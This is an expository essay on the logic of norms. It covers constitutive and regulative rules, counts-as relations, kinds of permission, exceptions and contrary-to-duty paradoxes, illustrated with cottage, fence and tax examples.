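The buyer of the cottage may sell it only if he owns it. A visitor to the plot can see whether there is a dog or a fence, but not who owns the cottage. Ownership depends on the norms by which an electronic signature counts as a contract and a contract counts as ownership. Philosophers disagree about whether such norms create something new or only connect facts with duties, and logicians disagree about what follows from them.

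### Searle's formula

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle distinguished regulative from constitutive rules. Table manners are regulative, because people would eat without them. The rules of chess are constitutive, because they create the activity they govern. Without them, people could push pieces of wood around a board, but nobody could give checkmate. Searle thought that marriage, money and promising also depend on constitutive rules. In his formula "X counts as Y in context C", X is anything that meets certain conditions, and Y is the institutional status it gains, as when a piece of printed paper counts as a five-euro note.

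The context matters because, as Liao and colleagues point out, a signature on a blank sheet does not make a contract. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, warn against confusing Searle's C, which stands for an institution, with the context K. They leave C out of their norms because logicians have not agreed on how to represent it. If the circumstances matter, whoever writes the code can add them to the condition, replacing (signature, contract) with (signature ∧ terms, contract).

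Searle also made the puzzling remark that constitutive rules regulate as well as constitute. Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, explain it with the example of a society in which fencing a field makes it property. This constitutive norm does not tell anyone what to do, but a separate regulative norm forbids people to enter property. The constitutive norm therefore regulates indirectly, by making the prohibition apply to the fenced field.

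### Ross and the word "tû-tû"

Alf Ross had offered a more deflationary account of such terms in his 1957 essay "Tû-Tû". He invented an island tribe whose members believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû, and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a ceremony of purification. The islanders think of tû-tû as a dangerous force or infection, but no such thing exists, and the word by itself refers to nothing. The two statements still make sense together, because they amount to a rule that can be stated without the word, namely that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo purification.

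Ross argued that "ownership" works in the same way. Lawyers hold that a person who buys or inherits a thing owns it, and that the owner can recover it from someone who takes it. In Ross's view, nothing exists between the purchase and the right to recover. The word conveniently connects many conditions with many consequences, which is the same saving that the two-table representation of a code provides. He thought lawyers could keep using the word but should stop looking for something it names.

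If Ross is right, it should be possible to remove ownership from a code without changing what people must do. Boella and van der Torre compare two versions of the law on fields:

- **Regulative norms only:** nobody may enter a fenced field, except that people may enter one close to a river.
- **With constitutive norms:** a fenced field counts as property, except that one close to a river does not, and nobody may enter property.

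Under both versions, a walker breaks the law by entering an ordinary fenced field but not by entering a fenced field by the river. Boella and van der Torre call the versions equivalent because the same violations occur in every situation.

This supports Ross, but the equivalence is limited to violations. In their sketch of a proof, Boella and van der Torre list the ban on entry among the results of both versions, even for the field by the river. The ban does apply there in the first version, where the permission only prevents entry from counting as a violation. In the second version, the field is not property, so the ban's condition is not met and no ban applies. The difference matters when other norms use the same term. If people must pay tax on their property, the second version exempts the field, while the first, which only permits people to walk across it, leaves the tax in place.

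The second version is also easier to change, since one new constitutive norm is enough to protect inherited fields. Boella and van der Torre compare this to data abstraction in programming, which lets a programmer change how data are stored without rewriting the procedures that use them. But constitutive norms add more rules, so they advise designers to consider how many regulative norms share a condition and how often the law is likely to change.

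Constitutive norms can also determine how the law changes. *Governing Governance* (King 2016) treats a government's vote for a new rule as an act that counts as enacting it. Determining whether such a change is legal is difficult because changing constitutive norms alters the institutional facts on which the legality of further changes may depend. Ross's translation is less natural here, though one could still describe an enactment as a condition under which courts must apply a new rule.

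The legal theorist Roversi objects that regulative rules plus some terminology cannot explain how participants react to the purpose of an institution. Suppose a couple marry only to get a residence permit, and a registrar protests that this is not what marriage is for. Her complaint seems to be about marriage itself rather than a breach of one of the rules that link weddings to duties, but on Ross's account the word "marriage" doesn't refer to anything. Ross could reply that a set of rules can have a purpose as a whole, and that the registrar is complaining that the couple misused the set. That reply seems adequate for this case, although Ross would have to concede that people must treat the rules as a unit to understand the complaint.

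Accounts also differ on what counts as a conclusion of a code. Rotolo observes that "this piece of paper counts as a five-euro bill" can be normative without directly stating an obligation, because it presupposes an institution that as a whole guides behaviour. On this view, which is close to Searle's, "the buyer owns the cottage" is one of a code's conclusions. For Ross, only the duties and permissions matter. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues mention a definition of equivalence that would suit him, under which two codes are equivalent if the same brute facts always lead to the same obligations, even if the intermediate institutional facts differ. Listing institutional facts separately is more common, and is useful even to followers of Ross because it shows people why a duty applies to them.

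### Logics of counts-as

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published an influential logic of counts-as in a paper on institutionalised power. They write A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". They wanted to describe the kind of power that a registrar has to marry a couple by pronouncing them married, and that a guest who speaks the same words lacks. This power is different from permission, since a registrar whose superior has forbidden her to hold weddings that day may still be able to marry people.

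Lindahl and Odelstad (2003) developed an algebraic theory of intermediate concepts, such as ownership, that stand between the grounds for a legal consequence and the consequence. Alberto Artosi and colleagues (2004) treated the counts-as relation as one of many normative conditionals that allow exceptions. Boella and van der Torre used the rules of input/output logic. In *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, Grossi, Meyer and Dignum started from the idea that counting as something means being classified as it.

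A counts-as relation is transitive if it can be chained. For example, if a signature counts as a contract and a contract counts as ownership, then the signature counts as ownership. The relation is reflexive if everything counts as itself.

| Account | Transitive | Reflexive | Context | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Sergot | yes | not assumed | an institution | no |
| Lindahl and Odelstad | yes | only within the grounds or within the consequences | left out | none built in |
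| Artosi and colleagues | only cumulatively | the basic conditional is | an institution | yes |
| Boella and van der Torre | yes | no | an extra condition | yes, by priority |
| Grossi and colleagues, weakest reading | yes | yes | a set of situations | only by changing the context |

Boella and van der Torre accepted reflexivity, the principle that X counts as X, in an earlier paper but later came to think it a mistake. In their view, constitutive norms sort brute facts into legal categories, and a fence is a brute fact, so it cannot also be the legal category it falls under. Grossi and colleagues distinguish three readings of "X counts as Y", from contextual classification up to a constitutive rule in the full sense. On the weakest reading, X counts as Y if every X is a Y in the context, so reflexivity holds because every fence is a fence. A stronger reading could exclude reflexivity by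 requiring that the classification hold in the context but not everywhere, since every fence is a fence in any context.

*Revisiting Constitutive Rules* suggests a reason for such disagreements: the phrase "counts as" covers two relations. In "bikes count as vehicles", it places one class of things inside another. In "raising a hand during an auction counts as making a bid", the gesture seems to generate the bid. Classification is naturally reflexive, but generation is not, since raising a hand does not bring about the raising of that hand.

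Transitivity has wider support. Jones and Sergot take it as an axiom. They also assume, as axioms, that if A counts as B and as C, then A counts as "B and C", and that if A and C each count as B, then "A or C" counts as B. They do not allow B to be weakened to "B or C". When a registrar's words count as guaranteeing that a couple are married, it would be bizarre to conclude that they also count as guaranteeing that the couple are married or Nixon is impeached. The same inference leads from mailing a letter to mailing or burning it.

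Boella and van der Torre get transitivity from two input/output rules. Suppose a fence counts as property, and property counts as taxable wealth. Strengthening the input turns the second norm into "a fence and property count as taxable wealth". Cumulative transitivity then removes "property" from the condition, so a fence counts as taxable wealth. They write that full transitivity would require adding identity, the rule behind reflexivity, but this derivation does not use it. Their first example chains two rules in the same way.

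Artosi and colleagues criticize Jones and Sergot's use of transitivity, which can prevent exceptions. At an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as a bid, but not if the person is only scratching their head. If every act that involves raising a hand counts as raising a hand, then so does scratching one's head with a raised hand, and by transitivity it also counts as a bid. Cumulative transitivity avoids this result because it would need the further premise that raising a hand and scratching one's head with it counts as a bid, which the auctioneer denies. Artosi and colleagues therefore keep reflexivity and cumulative transitivity but reject strengthening the input, so a new fact can block a conclusion.

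Jones and Sergot have no reflexivity axiom, so the problem arises differently. They add an operator Dₛ for what institution s recognises, and the principle that if A ⇒ₛ B, then Dₛ(A → B). An institution that recognises some facts also recognises whatever follows logically from them. If the auction house recognises that someone has raised a hand and scratched their head, it recognises that they have raised a hand, and so it must recognise a bid. Jonathan Gelati and colleagues (2002) objected to the account for this reason. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues attribute strengthening the input to Jones and Sergot. It is neither among the axioms just described nor derivable from them, but Dₛ has much the same effect.

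Boella and van der Torre handle exceptions by ranking the norms. One norm makes a fenced field property, and a higher-ranking one makes a fenced field by a river not property. The two norms contradict each other for a fenced field by a river, so only the higher-ranking one applies. Real codes seem to need some such method, because a forged signature or an underage buyer can prevent a contract. Reflexivity matters less in practice, because the brute facts can be supplied to the regulative norms in another way.

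### From the signature to the identity card

In the cottage example, where K = {⊤, e, c, d}, the conclusions about ownership follow in a few steps:

1. The signature e is in K, so the constitutive norm (e, l) makes the contract legal.
2. Since l now holds, (l, o) makes the buyer the owner.
3. No constitutive norm has o or any remaining fact as its condition, so the institutional facts are l and o.
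4. The regulative norm (o, i) obliges the owner to have an identity card, and the permissive norm (o, s) permits him to sell.

Step 2 applies a norm to the result of another norm. If constitutive norms could apply only to the original facts, the buyer would have a legal contract for a cottage that he did not own. This chaining is less controversial than deontic detachment, because the signature has already made the contract, whereas an obligation to have a fence does not guarantee that there will ever be one. Liao and colleagues apply constitutive norms as many times as possible but regulative norms only once. Under their procedure, the buyer must have an identity card but has no duty yet to carry it.

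Pigozzi and van der Torre record each duty together with the reason for it. In their notation, (signature, contract, payment) means that, given the signature, payment is obligatory because there is a contract. For the buyer the triple is (e, l ∧ o, i). Someone can dispute the duty by challenging the middle element, for instance by arguing that fraud makes the contract void. If a court agrees and declares that the buyer is not the owner, the buyer loses the permission to sell. He must still have an identity card, but now because (¬o, i) requires one of non-owners.

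### Which facts reach the regulative norms?

Once the constitutive norms have been used to derive the institutional facts, the regulative norms can be applied either to those facts alone or to the brute facts as well. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues compare these options with a small example. The regulative norms are (a, x) and (p, y), the constitutive norm is "b counts as p", and the facts are a and b. We might read a as "there is a dog", x as "there is a fence", b as "there is a signature", p as "there is a contract" and y as "the buyer pays".

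The constitutive norm yields p. If only p goes forward, the result is y, so the buyer must pay but has no duty to put up a fence, even though the dog is there. If a and b go forward along with p, the results are x and y. With I for the institutional facts and O for the operation that yields obligations, the two ways of joining the norms are:

- **Institutional facts only:** O(I(K)), which gives y.
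- **Brute facts as well:** O(K ∪ I(K)), which gives x and y.

(In both cases ⊤ also goes forward, so that unconditional norms still apply.)

The difference is large in the cottage regulations. If only l and o are passed to the regulative norms, one round of those norms yields only the duty to have an identity card. The duties about dogs and fences all disappear because their conditions are brute facts. The first method suits only a code that states every condition in legal terms, such as "animal kept on residential land" instead of "dog".

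Making counts-as reflexive also lets the first method derive x and y. The constitutive norms then yield a, b and p, which all serve as input to the regulative norms. The resulting obligations are correct, but the dog and the signature now appear among the institutional facts. Boella and van der Torre avoid this by keeping counts-as irreflexive and adding the brute facts back before applying the regulative norms. This design seems better because it separates the legal classification from the facts being classified and still allows norms to mention both.

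Colombo Tosatto and colleagues give rules for deriving results from constitutive and regulative norms combined. One rule is that if a counts as p and (p, x) is a regulative norm, then x is obligatory given a. The method that passes on brute facts needs a second rule, which is that if (a, x) is a regulative norm, then x is obligatory given a, and no constitutive norm is needed. They did not find a satisfactory way to state a completeness theorem for such combinations.

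The choice also matters for *The Jiminy Advisor*, where the formal definition of detachment contains a slip. In Definition 2, Liao and colleagues start with the brute facts K, apply the constitutive norms until nothing new appears, and then subtract K to get I, the set of institutional facts. They then derive the obligations by applying the regulative norms to I alone, so those norms cannot use the brute facts.

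Their Example 3.4 requires those facts. The smart speaker's manufacturer has two norms: registration in Norway counts as doing business legally there, and if the device finds a threat, the manufacturer must collect data without the users' explicit permission. The facts include the registration and the threat. Under the definition, the set I contains only the fact that the manufacturer is doing business legally, which does not meet the condition of the second norm. The manufacturer's norms should therefore yield no obligation, but the example lists the obligation to collect data. The household user has no constitutive norms, so I is empty, yet the example lists duties to protect privacy and to report the threat.

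The reading that works keeps I as the list of institutional facts and applies both regulative and permissive norms to K ∪ I. It agrees with Definition 8 in the same paper, which allows an argument for an obligation to start from brute facts as well as institutional ones. If we pool the norms of the manufacturer, the user and the law, the literal definition yields only the duty to comply with the European data protection regulation, because that is the only duty whose condition is an institutional fact. The corrected reading yields five duties: to comply with the law, to comply with the data protection regulation, to protect privacy, to report the threat and to collect data without explicit permission. Liao and colleagues also need the brute facts to check for violations, since otherwise a dog on the plot could not conflict with the duty to have no dog.

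### A duty to register is not a registration

The facts in K ∪ I do not include what is merely obligatory. Suppose the manufacturer is obliged to register in Norway but has not done so. Registration counts as doing business legally, so if we applied that constitutive norm to the content of the obligation, we could conclude that the manufacturer is already doing business legally. Liao and colleagues call this institutional wishful thinking. Unlike ordinary wishful thinking about duties, it also gives the imaginary act a legal status.

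Pigozzi and van der Torre turn the point into a general requirement called realism. Adding regulative or permissive norms to a code must never change the brute or institutional facts. In their example of a university's admission rules, adding a norm that forbids Chinese citizens to provide certified copies of their passports creates a new duty but does not make anyone a citizen or a student. The order used for the cottage meets this requirement because it applies all the constitutive norms before any regulative ones.

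One might draw a weaker conclusion from the duty to register, that the manufacturer *ought* to be doing business legally. This inference is harder to judge. Realism does not rule it out, because it does not introduce an unsupported fact. Pigozzi and van der Torre reject a similar inference about tuition fees. An accepted applicant must pay the fees, and paying them counts as being a self-funding student, but the applicant has no duty to be self-funding, since he may have a grant. The example is not entirely convincing, because a student whose grant covers the fees presumably has no duty to pay them either. The fault may therefore lie in the norm that accepted applicants must pay, rather than in the inference. A clearer example would be a driver who must pay for damage under a law by which payment counts as admitting liability. It would be odd to conclude that the driver also has a duty to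 admit liability.

Refusing all such inferences can still hide a conflict between norms. At the same university, submitting an essay counts as sitting an exam, and suspended students must not sit exams. Suppose a lecturer requires everyone on her list, including a suspended student, to submit an essay. The student cannot obey both norms, but we can detect the conflict only by applying the constitutive norm to what the lecturer requires. Liao and colleagues could record the conflict by listing "submit an essay" and "do not sit an exam" as contraries, but whoever writes the code would have to foresee it. It might be better to use constitutive norms to detect conflicts between obligations, but not to create new obligations.

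Having a duty can also confer a status. A law might provide that any company obliged to register counts as a regulated company. A company that ignored the obligation would still be regulated, because the condition is only that the duty exists. But conditions are plain descriptions, so the author of the code would need a separate term for "obliged to register".

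## Explicit and implicit permissions

The cottage regulations contain one permissive norm, which allows an owner to sell. It looks superfluous, since nothing else in the code forbids selling. It would add nothing in standard deontic logic, where "permitted" is defined as "not forbidden". Pigozzi and van der Torre call it naive to treat permission as merely the counterpart of obligation, but logicians long did so and studied permission much less than obligation.

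### Weak and strong permission

Von Wright made this definition standard in 1951 and later found it too narrow. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) quotes the distinction he drew in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if it is "not forbidden but subject to norm", which means that some authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. If the managers of a holiday park have never thought about drones, tenants have only a weak permission to fly them. The permission becomes strong once the managers write that tenants may fly drones.

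If weak permission were the only kind, no code could have gaps, since every act would be either forbidden or permitted. That suits a criminal court, which should not punish what no law forbids, but it suits a hospital less well. A nurse who finds no rule about a new treatment would probably ask before using it, but would not need to if a rule explicitly permitted it.

Alf Ross rejected the notion of a permissive norm. *Sin permiso* (Monti, 2013) reconstructs Ross's arguments, which also count against the distinction between weak and strong permission, and examines Alchourrón and Bulygin's replies. The basic worry is that permitting what nobody has forbidden changes nobody's obligations, and permitting something forbidden only removes all or part of a prohibition. The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio accepted permissive norms but thought they also depend on prohibitions, either abolishing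 an earlier one or limiting one in force at the same time.

### Permission from a higher authority

Bulygin replied in 1986 with a case in which permitting something nobody has forbidden does make a difference. He adapted a game the philosopher David Lewis described in 1979, in which a master's commands divide a slave's possible actions into forbidden and permitted ones. Weak permission is enough for Lewis's game because only one person gives commands.

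Bulygin added a second legislator, a Minister whom Rex appoints and whose commands bind the subjects as much as Rex's own. The Minister cannot alter anything that Rex has commanded or permitted. If Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and the Minister then prohibits hunting for the whole week, the prohibition has no effect on Saturday. If Rex had not issued the permission, his subjects would still have been free to hunt on Saturdays, but only until the Minister's ban.

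Two codes can therefore impose the same obligations today and still differ in how new legislation would change those obligations. Hansen and van der Torre report definitions by Boella and van der Torre that capture this difference. A norm is weakly redundant if removing it would not change the obligations in any context. It is strongly redundant if this remains true however legislators extend the code. Before the Minister acts, Rex's permission is weakly but not strongly redundant.

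A follower of Ross could answer that Rex has limited the Minister's powers and has told the hunters nothing. Legal systems contain norms about who may legislate on what, and Boella and van der Torre represent each authority's area of competence separately from its rank. But this answer concedes Bulygin's main point, since the limit on the Minister is neither a command to the subjects nor the absence of one. Explicit permission also seems the more natural way to describe a constitutional right. Citizens have a right to peaceful assembly, and it restricts every lower authority without the constitution having to list them.

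### Three definitions

In 2003 Makinson and van der Torre defined three kinds of permission for conditional norms. In the formulas below, G is the set of regulative norms, P is the set of permissive norms, K is the context, and out is any of the operations that yield obligations.

- **Negative permission:** x is permitted in K if ¬x ∉ out(G, K). This is weak permission, and it answers the question of whether anything forbids x.
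- **Static positive permission:** x is permitted in K if x ∈ out(G ∪ Q, K) for some Q ⊆ P with at most one member. It tells a citizen or a police officer whether the existing code explicitly allows a particular act, or implies such a permission.
- **Dynamic positive permission:** x is permitted on condition a if ¬z ∈ out(G ∪ {(a, ¬x)}, K) for some consistent context K and some z that is statically permitted in K. It tells a legislator whether prohibiting x on condition a would take away something that the code already allows.

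Adding facts can remove negative permissions but never create them, because a new fact may trigger a prohibition and, at this stage, cannot remove one. When obligations conflict, a person can lack negative permission both to do something and not to do it. On a plot with a cottage and a dog, for example, the regulations both require and forbid a fence, so the tenant lacks negative permission both to have a fence and to go without one.

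For static permission, one adds at most one permissive norm to the regulative norms, treats it as if it were an obligation, and counts whatever follows as permitted. Since one may also add none, everything obligatory is permitted. The limit of one permissive norm at a time goes back to von Wright. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) explains it with Alice, who may drink and may drive but may not drink and drive. The limit also allows a code to permit both opening a window and closing it. If both permissions were added together, the output would contain a contradiction, and in a logic closed under consequence everything would be permitted.

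The limit does not prevent every bad combination, because a permission can also combine with an obligation. Olszewski and colleagues consider a citizen of both Luxembourg and Poland. Luxembourg obliges its citizens to vote in European elections and Poland permits its citizens to vote, but nobody may vote twice. If a logic allows any two results to be joined, this person is permitted to vote in both countries. Checking that the combined result is consistent prevents this. The limit also excludes some harmless combinations. If adults may work and may vote, they can surely do both, but the code's author has to add a norm saying so.

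### The tax example

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues develop a small example from Makinson and van der Torre. The only regulative norm is (work, tax), which requires anyone who works to pay tax. The permissive norms are (adult, vote) and (adult, work). The static permissions depend on whether norms apply only once to the facts or, with reusable detachment, also to the results of other norms:

| Known facts | One step | Reusable |
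|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing |
| The person works | tax | tax |
| The person is an adult | vote, work | vote, work, tax |

In the second row, paying tax is permitted because it is obligatory. In the third, adding each permissive norm separately gives permission to vote and permission to work. One-step detachment ends there because working is not among the facts. Under reusable detachment, the permitted work meets the condition of (work, tax), so "tax" is added. It is added as a permission rather than an obligation because the derivation relies on a permissive norm, and an adult who has not taken a job does not owe the tax.

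The extra permission makes sense as part of the permission to work, because adults would not really be free to work if working obliged them to do something forbidden. Pigozzi and van der Torre's university example comes close to this situation. The university's rules allow Chinese citizens to apply but require prospective students to send a certified copy of their passport, which Chinese law forbids. If applying makes someone a prospective student, reusable permission covers the copy as well as the application, and the permission for the copy conflicts with the ban.

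However, a permission to pay tax, read on its own, is odd for an adult who never works. Aggregative detachment keeps the intermediate step in the conclusion, so it would instead permit adults to "work and pay tax". One should not then split this into separate permissions. Olszewski and colleagues show why splitting can be dangerous with Fred Feldman's medical example, in which a patient may take two medicines together, but the first is unsafe without the second.

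Dynamic permission gives different results for the same code. Suppose all we know about someone is that she has no job. No norm gives her a static permission to vote, since she may be sixteen. But a ban on voting by people without jobs would cover unemployed adults, whom the code permits to vote, so voting is dynamically permitted given that she has no job. Similarly, adults are dynamically permitted to pay tax, because a ban would cover working adults, who must pay it. This holds even under one-step detachment.

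The result about voting is useful as a report to the legislature, but "people without jobs may vote" would be misleading as a rule for citizens, because it omits the requirement that they be adults. In general, if x is dynamically permitted given a and b together, it is also dynamically permitted given a alone. The review of Audun Stolpe's alternative account, *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010), describes this "input weakening" as contested. The difficulty arises only with conditional norms, since static and dynamic permission coincide when there are no conditions.

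### Which permissions have complete proof systems?

Makinson and van der Torre obtained rules for static permissions by modifying the rules for obligations. Each modified rule, which they call a subverse rule, has a permission as one premise and as its conclusion. For example, the permission (adult, work) and the obligation (work, tax) yield the permission (adult, tax). No subverse rule has two permissions as premises, so these rules cannot combine Alice's two permissions.

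These rules are complete if every derivation for obligations can be rearranged to use each norm only once. To see why, suppose carrying the identity card were merely permitted, so that (i, k) was a permissive norm. The derivation that uses (i, k) once would still show that everyone may carry a card, but the one that uses it twice would have to combine two permissions.

Under reusable basic output, such a rearrangement is not always possible. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues give an example with three norms, (b, x), (¬b, y) and (y, b), and the conclusion (⊤, x). Suppose these norms mean that insured tenants may keep a dog, uninsured tenants must appoint an agent, and anyone with an agent must be insured. By the definition of static permission, every tenant may then keep a dog, insured tenants directly and uninsured tenants because they ought to be insured. But this reasoning uses the permission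 in both cases, so the subverse rules cannot reproduce it. This may not matter much, since a duty to be insured is a poor reason to let an uninsured tenant keep a dog.

Olszewski and colleagues extended the completeness results for static permission to newer logics that omit weakening of the output (WO) or check that combined results are consistent:

| Underlying operation | With WO | Without WO | Without WO, with a consistency check |
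|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | proved | proved | proved |
| Basic | proved | not proved | not proved |
| Reusable | proved | proved | proved |
| Reusable basic | not proved | not proved | not proved |

In basic output with a consistency check, deriving some conclusions requires using the permissive norm twice. The only derivation that uses it once would first have to combine two obligations that may contradict each other. Olszewski and colleagues add that a different set of rules might still be complete for the unproved basic cases.

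Negative permission has no complete proof system of this kind. Some rules hold for it, such as that anything negatively permitted given certain facts is also negatively permitted given none. But a derivation needs a starting point, and negative permissions come from the absence of norms. To establish one, we have to show that a prohibition cannot be derived. For dynamic permission, Makinson and van der Torre proved completeness results. Their methods don't work when the logic has a built-in consistency check, and Olszewski and colleagues leave that problem open.

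### Permissions as exceptions

In the example of Liao and colleagues, the professional bound by confidentiality may alert the authorities when clients are a threat to themselves or others, but does not have to. If a second norm requires the professional to report threats, the two duties seem to conflict. The permission can resolve this by creating an exception to confidentiality, which leaves only the duty to report.

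Hansen and van der Torre note that none of the three definitions covers exceptions, although creating exceptions is the main role of permissive norms in law. The norm of confidentiality still applies to a dangerous client, so alerting the authorities is not negatively permitted. It is statically permitted, but only because adding the permission to the obligations produces both "alert" and "do not alert", from which everything follows in a logic closed under consequence. The professional would therefore also have permission to burn the client's file.

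If the original norm were narrowed to require confidentiality only for clients who are not a threat, a professional who did not know whether a client was dangerous would have no duty to keep quiet. Piazza and Sabatini avoid this by attaching to each norm a list of statements that must not follow from what is known. Their example is the rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin unless it is night. The duty holds until someone establishes that it is night, and a duty of confidentiality could likewise hold until someone establishes a threat. Their proof system covers both permissions and obligations. They prove it complete for conclusions that belong to at least one extension (a consistent set of conclusions that the norms support).

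Boella and van der Torre keep the exception as a separate norm and rank the norms. Hansen and van der Torre illustrate the method with a prohibition on killing, a permission to kill in self-defence, and a further prohibition if the person killed is a police officer. The obligations are found in three steps:

1. Find the largest sets of regulative and permissive norms that are consistent with the facts when the permissive norms are used one at a time.
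2. Keep the sets that rank highest.
3. Derive the obligations from the regulative norms in those sets.

In an ordinary case of self-defence, the permission outranks the general prohibition, so killing is not forbidden. If the attacker is a police officer, the special prohibition outranks the permission, and the general prohibition also applies again. When Hansen and van der Torre wrote in 2008, nobody had studied the proof theory of this kind of permission.

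Olszewski and colleagues propose a simpler definition, under which something is obligatory if it follows from the regulative norms and there is no strong permission to the contrary. This handles confidentiality well. It does not handle the police officer, because the permission to kill in self-defence still applies and defeats the special prohibition too. Whoever writes the code would have to build that case into the condition of the permission. Rankings therefore seem necessary for codes whose exceptions have exceptions of their own. (Liao and colleagues rank arguments for permissions above arguments for obligations.)

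These methods let a permission outrank an obligation without removing the obligation from the code. Stolpe's theory comes closer to cancelling the obligation. When a permission contradicts an obligation, he gives the permission priority and contracts the set of obligations, giving up enough of them that the rest no longer imply the prohibition. This avoids the absurd permission to burn the file. He also replaces static and dynamic permission with two new concepts, "exemption" and "antithetic" permission. Alchourrón and Makinson first studied contraction to understand how legislators repeal part of a legal code, and with Peter Gärdenfors they developed it into a general theory of how to revise beliefs.

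Contraction may leave a choice about what to give up. For example, Rex's two commands about the gates together require the south gate to be open. If he now permits it to be shut, at least one command must be given up, but logic alone does not determine which. A ranking could determine this, so priorities are still needed even when permissions cancel obligations.

The two approaches can also differ in how much of an obligation they set aside. Suppose a single norm forbids a therapist to tell the police or the press about a client, and a permission allows her to tell the police about a threat. A method that ranks whole norms sets aside the whole prohibition, so she may also tell the press. If we instead contract what the norm implies, we can give up the ban on telling the police and keep the ban on telling the press. Ranking works equally well if we write the two prohibitions as separate norms.

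Bobbio's distinction suggests that whether a permission cancels a ban or outranks it depends on the permission's purpose. When a legislature permits something in order to abolish an earlier ban, cancellation seems the better description, because the ban should not return if the legislature later withdraws the permission. An exception such as the therapist's seems better described as outranking the ban, which should return if the exception is withdrawn. If the profession abolished the exception for dangerous clients, for example, the ordinary duty of confidentiality would apply to them again without anyone having to re-enact it.

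## Violated norms and conflicting norms

A fence on a plot where the code forbids fences may mean that the tenant has broken the rule, or that the rule does not apply to him. Alternatively, a second rule may require the fence, so that he breaks one rule by having it and another by not having it. Logicians separate these cases by asking what the norms detach:

| Case | What the norms detach | Example |
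|---|---|---|
| Violation | An obligation whose opposite is a fact | The buyer must have no dog, and he has one |
| Exception | Nothing from a general norm, although its condition holds, because a more specific norm or a permission takes precedence | A park bans fences but requires one wherever there is a dog |
| Moral dilemma | Obligations that nobody can meet together, with nothing in the code to settle the matter | The cottage requires that there be no fence, and the dog requires one |
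| Normative conflict | Institutional facts that exclude each other, again with nothing to settle the matter | One statute counts an electronic signature as a contract, and another denies that it is one |

Liao and colleagues define dilemmas and normative conflicts by the conclusions a code yields, not by its wording. Two norms can require opposite things without creating a dilemma, since a permission may create an exception to one of them. A normative conflict is a disagreement about the nature of a situation, such as whether a remark counts as blasphemy. It leads to a dilemma if, say, people must report blasphemy to the police, but it can also be harmless. For example, a conflict over who owns the cottage does not affect the duty to have an identity card.

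### Violation or exception?

The two fence rules in the cottage code produce a dilemma because neither is more specific than the other, since a cottage may have no dog and a dog may live somewhere other than a cottage. Parent and van der Torre discuss a version closer to Prakken and Sergot's, in which the ban on fences is unconditional. It has three rules: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if there is a dog, there must be a white fence.

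The second and third rules both contradict the ban and both have narrower conditions, but only the rule about dogs creates an exception. A narrower norm overrides a general one if it passes three tests:

1. The two norms require incompatible things.
2. The condition of one is narrower than the condition of the other.
3. It is still possible to obey the general norm when the narrower condition holds.

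The dog rule passes all three tests, because a tenant with a dog could still obey the ban by going without a fence. The rule about white fences fails the third test, because nobody can obey the ban where a fence already stands. It is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once someone has violated another obligation. A tenant with a fence and no dog has therefore broken the ban, while a tenant with a fence and a dog has not. Without the third test, anyone could escape a rule by breaking it, as long as another rule covered what to do after the violation.

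An exception may also lapse. In another example from Parent and van der Torre, you should not take a child's unattended bicycle, but if an elderly neighbour collapses, you should take it and go to call for help. If you are not going to call for help, you should leave the bicycle where it is. They call this return of the original prohibition reinstatement. Van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan argued that reinstatement holds for what the British philosopher W. D. Ross (not Alf Ross) called prima facie duties, which remain in force even when another duty outweighs them. They did not think it holds for all obligations, and gave obligations under uncertainty as a counterexample.

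They took the same view of the principle that one should not bring about a conflict. Suppose a woman has promised to attend a birthday party that she would rather miss. She leaves the coffee machine on at home, and halfway through the party she says she must go back to prevent a fire. She may well have to go back, but she was wrong to create the emergency.

### The gentle murderer

Contrary-to-duty obligations are hard for standard deontic logic (SDL). In Forrester's paradox (1984), Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. Smith does kill Jones. Let k be "Smith kills Jones" and g "Smith kills Jones gently".

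1. The first rule is O¬k.
2. The second rule and the fact k give Og.
3. Killing gently implies killing, so Og implies Ok, by the same reasoning that leads from mailing a letter to mailing or burning it.
4. O¬k and Ok together contradict axiom D.

Parent and van der Torre report a consensus against treating the contradiction as a sign that Smith is in a dilemma. Smith could have met every requirement by not killing Jones, and now that he is killing him, he can still do the less bad thing.

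Conditional obligations alone do not remove the problem. Since not killing implies not killing gently, O¬k yields O¬g, "Smith ought not to kill Jones gently". If obligations carry over to more specific circumstances, it follows that if Smith kills Jones, he ought not to do it gently. Carrying an obligation over only when it can still be met does not block this result, because Smith can meet the obligation not to kill Jones gently by killing him brutally. Parent and van der Torre attribute the problem to deriving a rule for wrongdoers from the rule they broke. They conclude that every deontic logic has difficulty combining the inference to weaker obligations with the inference to more specific conditions.

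### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm's paradox (1963) is older and has an extra rule, for the case in which the man does his duty:

1. A certain man ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. They also seem to imply that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Pigozzi and van der Torre go through three translations into SDL, using a variant about a man who should avoid fast food. With a for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", their translations are:

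| Sentence | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oa | Oa | Oa |
| 2 | O(a → t) | O(a → t) | a → Ot |
| 3 | ¬a → O¬t | O(¬a → ¬t) | ¬a → O¬t |
| 4 | ¬a | ¬a | ¬a |
| Result | Contradiction | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

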